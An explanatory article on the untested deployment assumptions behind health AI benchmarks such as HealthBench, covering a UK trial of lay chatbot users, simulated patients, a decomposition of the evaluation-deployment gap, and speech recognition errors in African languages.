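# Hidden deployment assumptions in AI model evaluations, and the settings where they break

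## What do model evaluations assume about the place of use?

An evaluation of an AI model is a test people run to decide something about the model, such as whether it has improved or is ready for patients to use. Most evaluations of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, start from a set of test items, such as written health questions. A scoring rule turns each answer into a number, and the model's score is the average. Someone then draws a conclusion from the score, usually about how well the model will serve its users. A benchmark is an evaluation whose items and scoring rule stay fixed so that researchers can compare models.

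Using a model's test score to predict how well it will work in practice means assuming conditions that the test items do not check. For example, a high score on written health questions suggests that a chatbot will help patients only if they can write such questions, read the replies, get a connection and reach a doctor when advised to. Deployment assumptions are untested conditions like these about the users, equipment or institutions present where the model will be used. When they do not hold, the model's performance in use can differ from its test score, and this difference is called the evaluation-deployment gap.

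### Validity

Validity is how well a test score supports the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. The same score can be valid for one purpose and useless for another. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a drinking glass. A good glass for a toddler, who may drop it, differs from a good glass for serving wine to one's boss. Construct validity concerns whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. External validity concerns whether the result holds outside the test conditions, and consequential validity concerns what happens once people interpret the result and act on it.

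Deployment assumptions mostly concern external and consequential validity, which machine learning research has tended to leave aside. Hutchinson and colleagues sampled 200 papers from leading language processing and computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2021. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data with the same distribution as the training data, and only 53 used test data with a different distribution (some did both). Testing on data with the same distribution is a sensible way to find out whether a learning method works, but it provides little evidence of how a model would perform in a clinic whose patients differ from those in the data.

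Medicine has older terms for the same problem. A diagnostic test's sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom it correctly flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. A randomised trial assigns people by chance to receive a tool or go without it, so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the tool. A trial can measure what happened to the people who received a tool's answers, but most evaluations of language models, like sensitivity and specificity, measure only the answers.

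### HealthBench and its scoring

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025, is a good place to look for deployment assumptions because it is among the more careful benchmarks and because much depends on it. OpenAI reports in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions each week, and it names HealthBench among the tests it uses to measure progress.

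Each of the benchmark's 5,000 conversations ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, a language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed, and the developers then filtered them for relevance and realism. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the criteria for a good reply to each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese counterpart to the benchmark, reports a total of 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

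Each criterion carries points, positive for desirable content and negative for errors and dangers. Another language model, GPT-4.1, reads the reply and decides whether it meets each criterion. The score for a conversation is then:

score = (sum of points for all criteria met) ÷ (sum of all positive points available)

Suppose a conversation has three criteria worth +9, +6 and +5, and a fourth worth −8 for making an error. A reply that meets the first two but also makes the error scores (9 + 6 − 8) ÷ 20, or 0.35. The model's overall score is the mean of its scores over all conversations, clipped between 0 and 1.

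Even physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found a split in 22.5% of the cases that two or more physicians had graded. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation raised the odds of a split about two and a half times, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. The effect explains only about 3% of the variation, but it matters here because a question that leaves out where the asker lives and what care is nearby lacks context that a physician would want.

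OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, 525 cases in which the user is a clinician. It appeared together with a free version of ChatGPT for verified clinicians in the United States (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). The newer test has begun to replace the older one in outside comparisons. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) screened 388 health benchmarks for a combined index and reran eight of them on eight models. It dropped HealthBench, which no longer separated the models well, and kept HealthBench Professional. None of the five benchmarks in the final index is mainly about helping patients and the public. The collaboration could determine a country or region for 338 of the index's 1,034 tasks, and 318 of those were set in the United States.

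### Five groups of assumptions

HealthBench's design makes five kinds of assumptions about its users: who they are, what language they ask in, what connection they have, whose account they use, and what help is within reach. Most other chatbot benchmarks share these assumptions.

Assumptions about the user concern whether people can identify what matters in their situation and put it into a message. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, used a language model to label the 3,692 HealthBench conversations in which the asker is a layperson. About 94% are in everyday language and 88% are short, so the benchmark does not assume its users are doctors. But a language model wrote most of the conversations, based on physicians' ideas of what people ask. To allow for incomplete questions, 594 HealthBench conversations test whether the model seeks missing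 context. Only 1.9% of the lay conversations indicate that the asker or patient is over 65, although the true share may be higher, because the label depends on a cue in the text and most conversations give no age. It is hard to say how many people these assumptions misdescribe. The nearest official measure is of digital skills. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, found that these skills were uneven among internet users in 2025, with communication the strongest.

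Every HealthBench item is text, so the benchmark assumes that the user can read the reply. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, put the number of people aged 15 and over without basic literacy at 739 million in 2024, about one in seven. Language further limits which users HealthBench represents, since 81.5% of its lay conversations are in English. That share is low for the field. Across the six consumer health benchmarks that Rajkomar and colleagues examined, it was 96.4%.

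The scoring rule does not account for the user's connection or device. The grading model receives only the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, so a reply that took two minutes to load, or used up the last of a prepaid data bundle, earns the same points as one that appeared at once. Retries during a benchmark run also hide failures that a user would experience. When the InclusionMed Collaboration tested its models, it repeated invalid runs and counted as failures only those that stayed invalid after the retries. For this reason, Pant, Shah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking AI for low-resource contexts* that evaluators should assess the whole deployed system, including its hardware and network, instead of the model alone.

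About 6 billion people were online in 2025 and 2.2 billion were not, according to *Progress and Gaps* (2025), a summary by the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs of annual figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Internet use is higher in richer countries, at 94% of people in high-income countries and 23% in low-income ones, according to TV Technology's *ITU: 6 Billion Now Online Globally*, which cites the same figures. ITU also put use at 85% in urban areas and 58% in rural ones. People who are online may still lack the connection that a benchmark assumes. 5G networks cover 84% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones, and people in rich countries use nearly eight times as much mobile data, according to CADE's *Global internet use reaches 6 Billion*, which cites the ITU report. These last figures matter more for voice and images than for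 text-only chatbots, which need far less than a 5G network.

Sole ownership is the assumption that only one person uses each account and device. A HealthBench conversation has a single user, with no earlier messages from a sister or a neighbour in the history and nobody else who might later read the exchange. In about 15% of the lay conversations, the user asks about a child, a parent, a partner, another relative or a friend, but the benchmark does not cover several people using one phone. ITU's *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025) reports that 82% of people aged ten and over own one worldwide, compared with 53% in low-income economies, and that ownership is 87% among men and 78% among women. People without a phone often borrow one, as children do from their parents. Owners may share too, so the ownership figures probably understate how many people use a phone that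 others can open.

The last group of assumptions concerns institutional backstops, the people or bodies that a test relies on to catch or repair a model's errors, such as a specialist, an emergency service or a regulator. HealthBench gives points for sending people to care when they need it, which OpenAI calls "appropriate escalation". Physicians reached a clear majority verdict on 453 of its 482 conversations about emergency referral. Among these, *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) counts 139 emergencies, 180 cases that depend on further facts and 134 non-emergencies, so a model that sends everyone to hospital will not do well. But the points reward only the advice, and its value to the patient depends on whether there is a hospital to go to. In 2023 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that about 4.5 billion people lacked full coverage of essential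 health services in 2021. That measure is much broader than the absence of emergency care, so it indicates the scale of the problem but not the number of people for whom a referral would be no help.

### What happens to a score when the place changes

Researchers in Japan have tested whether HealthBench can be reused there. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge whether each of the 5,000 cases would suit Japanese medicine. The model judged the situation directly applicable in 82.1% of cases, but the scoring criteria in only 39.1%. People fall ill in much the same ways in different countries, but the right advice depends on local drugs, guidelines and services. The percentages are a rough guide because they rest on a model's judgement.

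In a later study, *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) scored 18 models on two Japanese versions of 79 of the patient-facing conversations, one translated only by machine and one that physicians had adapted to Japanese practice. One conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, concerns acute chest pain, and a criterion worth nine points requires the reply to tell the user to call an ambulance. The machine-translated criterion still required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of the 54 replies, three from each model, met it. After the physicians changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of the replies met the criterion. The other six recommended an ambulance or an emergency department but didn't give the number. One unchanged reply from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 on the whole conversation under the translated criteria and 0.84 under the adapted ones.

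Adapting the benchmark to Japan, rather than only translating it, raised average scores by just 0.027 and left the ranking of the models much the same (a rank correlation of 0.817, where 1 would mean an identical order). But the verdict flipped on 17.7% of the criteria whose wording had changed, compared with 7.3% when the grader marked unchanged criteria again. The translation could have been enough for finding out which of two models is better at Japanese health questions, but not for finding out whether a model gives safe advice about chest pain in Japan. How much a broken assumption matters depends on the conclusion being drawn, and a stable leaderboard is not evidence that the assumptions hold.

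Japan is an easy case because it has an ambulance service, so changing the telephone number was enough to fix the criterion. Where there is no ambulance service, the criterion would have to reward different advice, perhaps on how to arrange transport and what to do on the way. HealthBench includes 1,098 conversations on global health, and OpenAI had physicians look for replies that did not fit the local healthcare context. GPT-4.1 scored 0.398 on the global health conversations in English, compared with 0.661 on emergency referrals. The benchmark can therefore detect some replies that do not suit the local setting, provided that the conversation shows where the user is and the criteria describe what is available there.

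### Where the idea comes from

The observation that technology reflects its designers' surroundings predates language models. It comes from research on information and communication technologies for development (ICT4D), which studies computing in poor communities. In *Information Systems and Developing Countries* (2002), ICT4D scholar Richard Heeks of the University of Manchester compared a system's design with the reality in which people use it along seven dimensions, including technology, staff skills, work processes, and time and money. He argued that the wider the gap between design and reality, the more likely the system is to fail. The gap tends to be wide when a design is imported from a rich country. In these terms, a deployment assumption is an unwritten part of the design, and the remedy is to change the design or the local conditions until they match.

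Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in India, was less hopeful about redesign. In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011), he argued that technology amplifies the existing capacity and intentions of people and institutions. Even when everyone has access to the same tool, those with more education, money and connections get more out of it. If he is right, a perfectly localised chatbot could still help most the people who already have a good clinic nearby, and a single average score would hide this difference. But a chatbot may also supply a missing capacity, for instance by explaining a prescription aloud to someone who cannot read it. Only observing users can settle which effect is larger, as neither Heeks nor Toyama was writing about tests of language models.

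In machine learning, Hutchinson and colleagues traced how evaluators come to treat accuracy as a stand-in for fitness for use. They start from the goal of understanding a model together with its "ecosystem", the people and technical systems around it, and identify six assumptions that shrink this goal step by step:

- Consequentialism: only the direct consequences of using the model count, and not, for example, how its makers obtained the data.
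- Abstractability from context: the model's inputs, its predictions and the correct answers can stand in for the whole setting.
- Input myopia: once the model has made its prediction, the evaluator can ignore the input, and with it the question of which people the model served badly.
- Quantifiability: a single number can express the effect on each person, and the evaluator can average these numbers across people.
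- Equivalent failures: every wrong answer is equally bad.
- Test data validity: accuracy on the test data is a good estimate of accuracy in use.

At the end of the chain of assumptions, the goal has become the probability that a prediction ŷ equals the correct answer y, measured on a sample. HealthBench drops the assumption that all failures are equivalent, since its points make a missed emergency count for more than a clumsy sentence, and its separate scores by theme retain some information about the input. It keeps the assumptions about context and test data, and all five groups of deployment assumptions fall under these two. A weak connection, a shared phone or an absent ambulance is context that the score leaves out. Users who write differently from the simulated ones, or who cannot write at all, make the test data unrepresentative. Missing context remains a problem even if the questions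 are perfectly realistic. The two kinds of assumption also need different checks, because conversation records can show how people ask but not what they do afterwards.

### The same assumptions in rich countries

The same problem arises in rich countries. About a third of adults in the United States use AI tools for health information or advice, and Rajkomar and colleagues cite a March 2026 poll in which use was disproportionately high among people without health insurance, often because they found care hard to reach or afford. Advice to see a doctor may be correct and earn full marks in an evaluation, yet be of little use to them. Rajkomar and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which use peaked in the evening, when most doctors' offices are closed. If people turn to a chatbot partly because they lack care, its users will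 tend to have less help to fall back on than the general population, and a national average of access to doctors will overstate their access.

Older people can belong to several of these groups at once. Americans aged 65 and over make 550 visits to doctors' offices per 100 people a year, more than three times the rate of those aged 18 to 44, yet they are nearly absent from the lay conversations in HealthBench. They may also have poor eyesight, an old phone, or a relative who types for them. A farmer in a wealthy country can have a new phone and a good education and still live an hour from the nearest emergency department. A country's income is therefore a poor guide to whether a test result will apply there.

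## What changes when ordinary people ask the questions?

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that members of the public will get as much out of a chatbot as the researchers who evaluate it. Their trial involved 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom, where most adults can read, go online and see a doctor without paying, so it could leave most other deployment assumptions in place. The chatbots did well when the researchers entered the medical cases themselves, and much worse when the participants asked the questions.

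### The trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, from a cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the researchers merged their lists into an answer key. Each scenario described the patient's daily life and medical history in more detail than the case required, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

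The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model through a chat window, either GPT-4o (OpenAI), Llama 3 (Meta) or Command R+ (Cohere). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants read a scenario as though it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Each person completed up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group. They counted a response as correct on conditions if it named at least one condition in the answer key, and they did not penalize wrong ones.

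Given the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports success rates of more than 40% for people who used search tools and about 35% for those who used chatbots.

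The fall from 95% to 34% in naming the illness is the best-known result, but a patient's choice of action matters more, and accuracy there fell by only about 12 points. Even if every participant had received and followed the model's advice on the full scenario, more than four in ten would have made the wrong choice. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was.

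None of the trial's participants was ill, and people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Ethan Goh, who leads a network at Stanford University that evaluates medical AI, raises this point in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to write clearly, so it is hard to say which way this biases the result. The participants were also English speakers from an online research panel who are used to typing on a screen, so the trial probably understates the difficulties other people would have. The researchers also replaced 98 participants because the models had failed to respond in time, so the results leave out those failures, as benchmark results do when failed requests are repeated.

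### Where the information was lost

Part of the loss occurred because some conversations never mentioned a relevant condition, leaving the user no correct answer to accept. Bean and colleagues searched every conversation and found at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of those with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. When given the whole scenario, the same models identified one between 91% and 99% of the time.

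To find out why, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and the other nine never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out where the pain was and how often it came, and Command R+ suggested indigestion. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher on the trial, told Science News that people tend to give information gradually rather than all at once.

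Two participants given the scenario about bleeding around the brain told GPT-4o about a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The first wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark, quiet room. The second wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to go to an emergency room. Andrew Bean, the lead researcher, told the New York Times that "very, very small words make very big differences", The Star reports. But the second message also mentioned the sudden onset, which is the symptom that most clearly points to a bleed. A doctor would have asked how the headache began. Even without that fact, the first reply was poor, because a stiff neck with sensitivity to light can be a sign of meningitis.

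The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer at first, then added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. Two others focused on an irrelevant term, in one case "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line, neither of which would help someone in Britain.

A second loss occurred between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than the model's full list. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, members of the research team write that the relevant diagnosis was often in the chat, but participants did not always notice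 it or remember it at the end. Some participants judged the answer by how it came across, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A few did well, including one who steered Llama 3 back to the right conclusion after it misread the symptoms in a conversation about kidney stone pain.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

A trial with more than a thousand people is slow and expensive, so a cheaper test that revealed the same problems would be useful. Bean and colleagues tried two. The first used 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing exam questions. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a human candidate, but their scores were largely unrelated to how participants did with the same model on the same condition. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions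 while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

The second test replaced the human participants with simulated patients, as evaluators increasingly do. The researchers gave GPT-4o a scenario and told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep its messages short and seek help from another model. They ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, for 300 conversations in total. The simulated patients chose the right action in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, both well above the rates for human participants.

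Evaluators could correct for a simulation that was too optimistic by a constant amount. To check whether the gap was constant, the researchers fitted a line predicting human accuracy in each scenario from simulated accuracy. A constant gap would give a slope of 1. The slope was between 0.20 and 0.33 for the choice of action, depending on the model, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, which amounts to no relationship. The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, all ten runs chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one, whereas people given the same scenario and model differed from one another.

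The human participants and the simulated patients worked from the same scenarios, so the difference must come from how they used them. A language model is probably much better than a layperson at picking out the medically important details, even when told to behave like one. This is a reason to be cautious about HealthBench, where a language model wrote most of the conversations. The result comes from one simulator and one set of instructions from 2024. A simulator built from records of real patients' messages might do better, but its developers would still have to compare it with people to find out.

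### The gap as a sum of broken assumptions

Researchers had already seen models do worse outside exam conditions, even without lay users. In 2024 Paul Hager and colleagues gave language models cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records, and performance fell by up to 15% compared with licensing exams. An exam question supplies all the relevant facts at once, but in a hospital the information can be incomplete and change as the case develops. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) use both this result and the British trial to argue that such gaps come from unstated assumptions.

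They express the evaluation-deployment gap as a sum. Let R_B(f) be the performance of a model f on a benchmark and R_D(f) its performance in deployment. Then, approximately:

R_D(f) − R_B(f) = Σ Γ_a

The sum runs over the assumptions a that separate the benchmark from real use, and Γ_a (gamma) is the change in performance from dropping assumption a. If every assumption holds, each Γ_a is close to zero and the benchmark score is a good guide to deployment. In the British trial the difference is 34 − 95, or −61 percentage points, but Raman and colleagues report each contribution as a positive number of points lost.

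Raman and colleagues sort the assumptions by the data needed to test them. A task assumption concerns the conversation itself, such as who writes the question or whether there is more than one exchange. Evaluators can test it by collecting real conversations and checking whether the prompts and replies have the same statistical distribution as those in the benchmark. An outcome assumption concerns what happens outside the conversation, such as whether the user accepts the advice, or whether a proxy outcome tracks the result that matters. Evaluators can test it only by observing what people do. Developers can therefore repair a broken task assumption by building a more realistic benchmark, but they can't learn from any collection of conversations whether a patient went to hospital. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that real assumptions lie on a spectrum and that some need both kinds of data.

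To apply this to the trial, they started from the benchmark result and dropped one assumption at a time:

| What changes at each step | Relevant condition named | Points lost | Type of assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: the model answers a doctor-written scenario in one message | 95% | – | – |
| Laypeople write the query, still in one message | 83% | 12 | Task |
| The query becomes a live dialogue | 64% | 19 | Task |
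| The user's final answer counts, instead of the model's | 34% | 30 | Outcome |

The two task assumptions account for 31 points of the gap and the outcome assumption for 30. Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap, so they argue for writing down a benchmark's assumptions and testing in stages.

### How firm the shares are

The even split depends on the order of the steps, as Raman and colleagues partly concede. They call the formula a rough way of ranking assumptions and note that swapping the first two steps could change the 12 and the 19 but not their total of 31. That total stays fixed only if the outcome assumption comes last.

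Suppose instead that the outcome assumption comes first. In live dialogue, users ended up naming a relevant condition about 53% as often as the models did (34 ÷ 64). If the same proportion held for the models' answers to the doctors' text, users would have named a relevant condition in about 50% of cases (0.53 × 95). The outcome assumption would then account for 45 points and the two task assumptions together for 16. Nobody has measured that proportion for the doctors' text, so these figures are no more correct than the originals, but they show that the same data also fit a very different split between the part of the gap that a better benchmark could fix and the part it could not.

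The 64% is also open to question. Bean and colleagues found a relevant condition in a larger share of conversations for each of the three models, with an average of about 69%. The two teams may have scored the conversations differently. If we use 69% instead of 64%, the task assumptions would account for 26 points and the outcome assumption for 35.

The last share is whatever the first two steps leave unexplained. In their plain-language summary, *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), Raman and colleagues call it "decision mediation" and describe it as whether patients follow what the model tells them. But the trial recorded whether participants named a relevant condition when explaining their choice, and a person can follow a chatbot's advice to go to hospital without remembering why. Participants also listed about 40% fewer conditions than the models had suggested,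 so they would have left out some correct ones even if they had picked at random. The 30 points therefore include the effects of forgetting, disbelief, poor selection and short answers, and each needs a different remedy.

User behaviour also affects accuracy earlier, at the step to live dialogue, where the user decides what to reveal, which questions to answer and when to stop. These choices appear in the record, so they count as a task assumption under the definition, but a developer cannot correct for them just by rewriting test questions. The fall in accuracy at this step is odd, since a conversation would normally contain more information than a single message. One possible reason is that users led the models away from the right condition. Several participants asked closed questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which a model can answer without naming that condition.

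The decomposition covers only naming conditions. When choosing what action to take, the models alone were right in 56% of cases and their users in about 44%, and nobody has decomposed that 12-point gap in the same way. It might split quite differently, since "go to hospital" is easier to remember than a list of possible illnesses.

### Studies with newer models

The models in the British trial date from 2024. The Star reports that OpenAI told the New York Times it had since phased out the model it supplied and that its current models were much better at health questions. Several studies from 2026 use newer models, but each covers only some of the steps between a person's symptoms and their decision.

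*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), Google's study of an experimental system of the same name, is by far the largest. The researchers recruited 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. The users described their own symptoms, so the objection about made-up scenarios does not apply. One version had no instructions about how to conduct the conversation and let the user lead it, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these worked through questions that doctors learn to ask, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse, and two chose their own questions.

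The interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one. A list counted as accurate if one of its first five diagnoses matched what a clinician had told the participant. The versions with doctors' questions were accurate in 77.5% of cases and the versions that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians who read the same transcripts produced less accurate lists than SymptomAI did, but the physicians could not ask their own questions.

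These figures look better than the 66% to 73% of conversations in which the older models mentioned a relevant condition, but the two studies used different illnesses, participants and scoring. The accuracy figures also come only from the 1,228 participants, about 9% of the total, who reported a clinician's diagnosis. These participants resembled the rest in age, sex and weight, but they had all been able to see a clinician, so the figures exclude anyone who turned to the chatbot because they had no doctor to see. The study measured the chatbot's diagnosis, not what users understood or did next.

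A smaller study in The Lancet came closer to ordinary care. At a clinic in Boston, 98 patients talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment, and its suggestions matched the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the chatbot improved anyone's decisions. Patients also had a physician watching and an appointment already booked, so the study did not test the chatbot without those safeguards.

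The 12-point gap attributed to who writes the query combines the effects of how people word a message and what they leave out. Other researchers' tests of newer models, run without lay users, make it possible to separate the two. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 60 cases from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health as patients' messages, without adding or removing any facts. A physician checked the rewrites and had eight replaced. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recommended an acceptable level of urgency for 81.8% of the original cases and 78.7% of the rewritten ones. When the researchers added an instruction to answer the rewritten message with a single letter, the figure rose to 84.4%. Everyday wording seems to have little effect on these models' performance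 as long as the facts are complete.

Part of an apparent gap may come from the grading. On the four clearest emergencies, graders marked half of the free-text answers as not urgent enough, but only 21% of the one-letter answers to the same messages. All of the failed free-text answers had recommended same-day care. The scale had no category between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", so graders had to choose the nearest one, "within 24–48 hours", which counted as wrong.

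Models still diagnose poorly when important facts are missing. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study* describes a test of versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. The models were wrong about 80% of the time when they had only the limited information available early in a case, but did well once it was more complete. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, a study of outpatients with low back pain, both models generally made better diagnoses from a structured questionnaire than from the patient's main complaint alone.

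The 2026 evidence does not show whether the 61-point gap has narrowed. To find out, researchers would need to test a current model alone, in conversation, and through its users' final answers, all in one trial. The closest match is a trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. It compared AI assistance with ordinary internet search among 6,360 participants and finished in July 2025. Newer models appear to handle lay language well and can obtain more information when their developers set them up to interview people, but it is unknown whether users make better decisions as a result.

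### Would better questions close the task part?

Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask, and the answers provide most of the information needed for a diagnosis. In a 1975 British study, described by Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. If a chatbot could take a history equally well, it would matter much less who wrote the first message. Andrew Bean has called for chatbots to ask follow-up questions as doctors do, and so has the American Academy of Family Physicians in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026).

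SymptomAI is the best evidence that chatbots do better when they interview the user, since all four interviewing versions beat the user-led one. People also seem willing to answer. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found in four small studies, with 163 participants in total, that people valued a chatbot that asked for context, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. In a blinded comparison, they rated it as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. Ratings are only a proxy outcome, but these are evidence against the worry that users would lose patience. Companies are also moving in this direction. According to OpenAI figures reported by The Star, current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the version in the British trial.

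A model that asks more questions may still ask the wrong ones, or ask them too late. Hua and colleagues wrote four cases that begin with a vague, harmless-sounding message and become more worrying as the patient reveals more. In July 2026 they gave the cases to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of twelve combinations of case and model. In nine of the twelve, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions, although several of these replies also asked some. A patient in pain or tired may read the advice and close the chat before reaching the questions.

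A short instruction to find out the important facts before giving advice eliminated the early advice in all twelve combinations, but it was less effective at getting models to ask the decisive question. In one case, the patient first blames their vomiting on food poisoning and only later mentions that they have diabetes and have skipped an insulin injection, a potentially fatal combination. None of the three models began by asking about long-term illness or regular medication without the instruction, and one did with it. This suggests that it is easier to get a model to ask questions before advising than to get it to ask the right ones, though the study is a small demonstration with scripted patients, and each combination ran only once.

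An interview also depends on the assumption that the user can read, understand and answer each question. Some people do not know the name of their medicine, or that a recent long journey could explain a painful leg. Each additional exchange is also another point at which a user can give up.

Suppose better questions allowed a chatbot talking to a layperson to do as well as one reading the doctors' text, naming a relevant condition in 95% of cases. If the outcome assumption still lowered that figure by 30 points, users would name a relevant condition in 65% of cases. If users still named one about 53% as often as the chatbot did, the figure would be 50%. Both results would be better than the control group's in the British trial but far below 95%. The remaining loss depends partly on how the chatbot presents its conclusion. Participants in the trial struggled to choose among an average of two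 suggestions, whereas SymptomAI's interviews get full marks if the right answer is anywhere on a list of five.

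## What changes when users cannot read well or speak another language?

Everyone in the British trial could type a message in English and read the reply. For people who cannot, a chatbot can fail in three further ways. Speech recognition or translation may change the question before it reaches the model. The model may give a worse answer in the user's language than it would in English. Or the user may be unable to follow a correct answer. A benchmark of written English questions misses all three failures, because it gives the model clean English text and doesn't test whether a user understands the reply. In Raman and colleagues' terms, a garbled question or a worse answer breaks a task assumption, which evaluators can check from recordings and transcripts. An answer that the user cannot follow breaks an outcome assumption.

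### How a spoken question gets changed

Many voice assistants for low-resource settings are chains of separate programs. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five such farm-advice services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. In the paper's example, a bean farmer in Kenya's Embu County phones a service and asks in Swahili when to plant. A speech recogniser turns the recording into Swahili text, a translation model turns the text into English, and a language model writes an answer using a weather forecast and a library of farming guides. The answer is then translated into Swahili and read out by a synthetic voice. An English benchmark tests only the language model, although a word the recogniser gets wrong affects every later step.

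Researchers usually measure recognisers by their word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

If someone says "my baby is breathing slowly" and the transcript reads "my baby breeding slowly now", one word is wrong, one is missing and one is extra. That makes three errors for five spoken words, a word error rate of 60%. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

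*WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors in 19 African languages, using recordings of people describing pictures in their own words. The best ready-made system that covered all 19 languages, Omnilingual-7B, had an average error rate of 52.3%. OpenAI's Whisper supports four of the languages, and its error rates on those ranged from 78% to 117%. Fine-tuning, which means further training on recordings in each language, brought the average for a smaller Omnilingual model down to 31.5%. Its error rates ranged from 11.2% in Luganda, spoken in Uganda, to 69.2% in Ikposo, spoken in Togo and Ghana.

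General-purpose models that accept audio directly also make many errors. In *AfriVox-v2*, Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on mostly unscripted speech in 14 African languages and found an average error rate of 32.1%. Sahara-v2, a speech recogniser from their company, Intron Health, averaged 23.8%. The comparison may favour Sahara-v2 slightly, because the team cleaned much of the data by reviewing clips on which their best model made unusually many errors.

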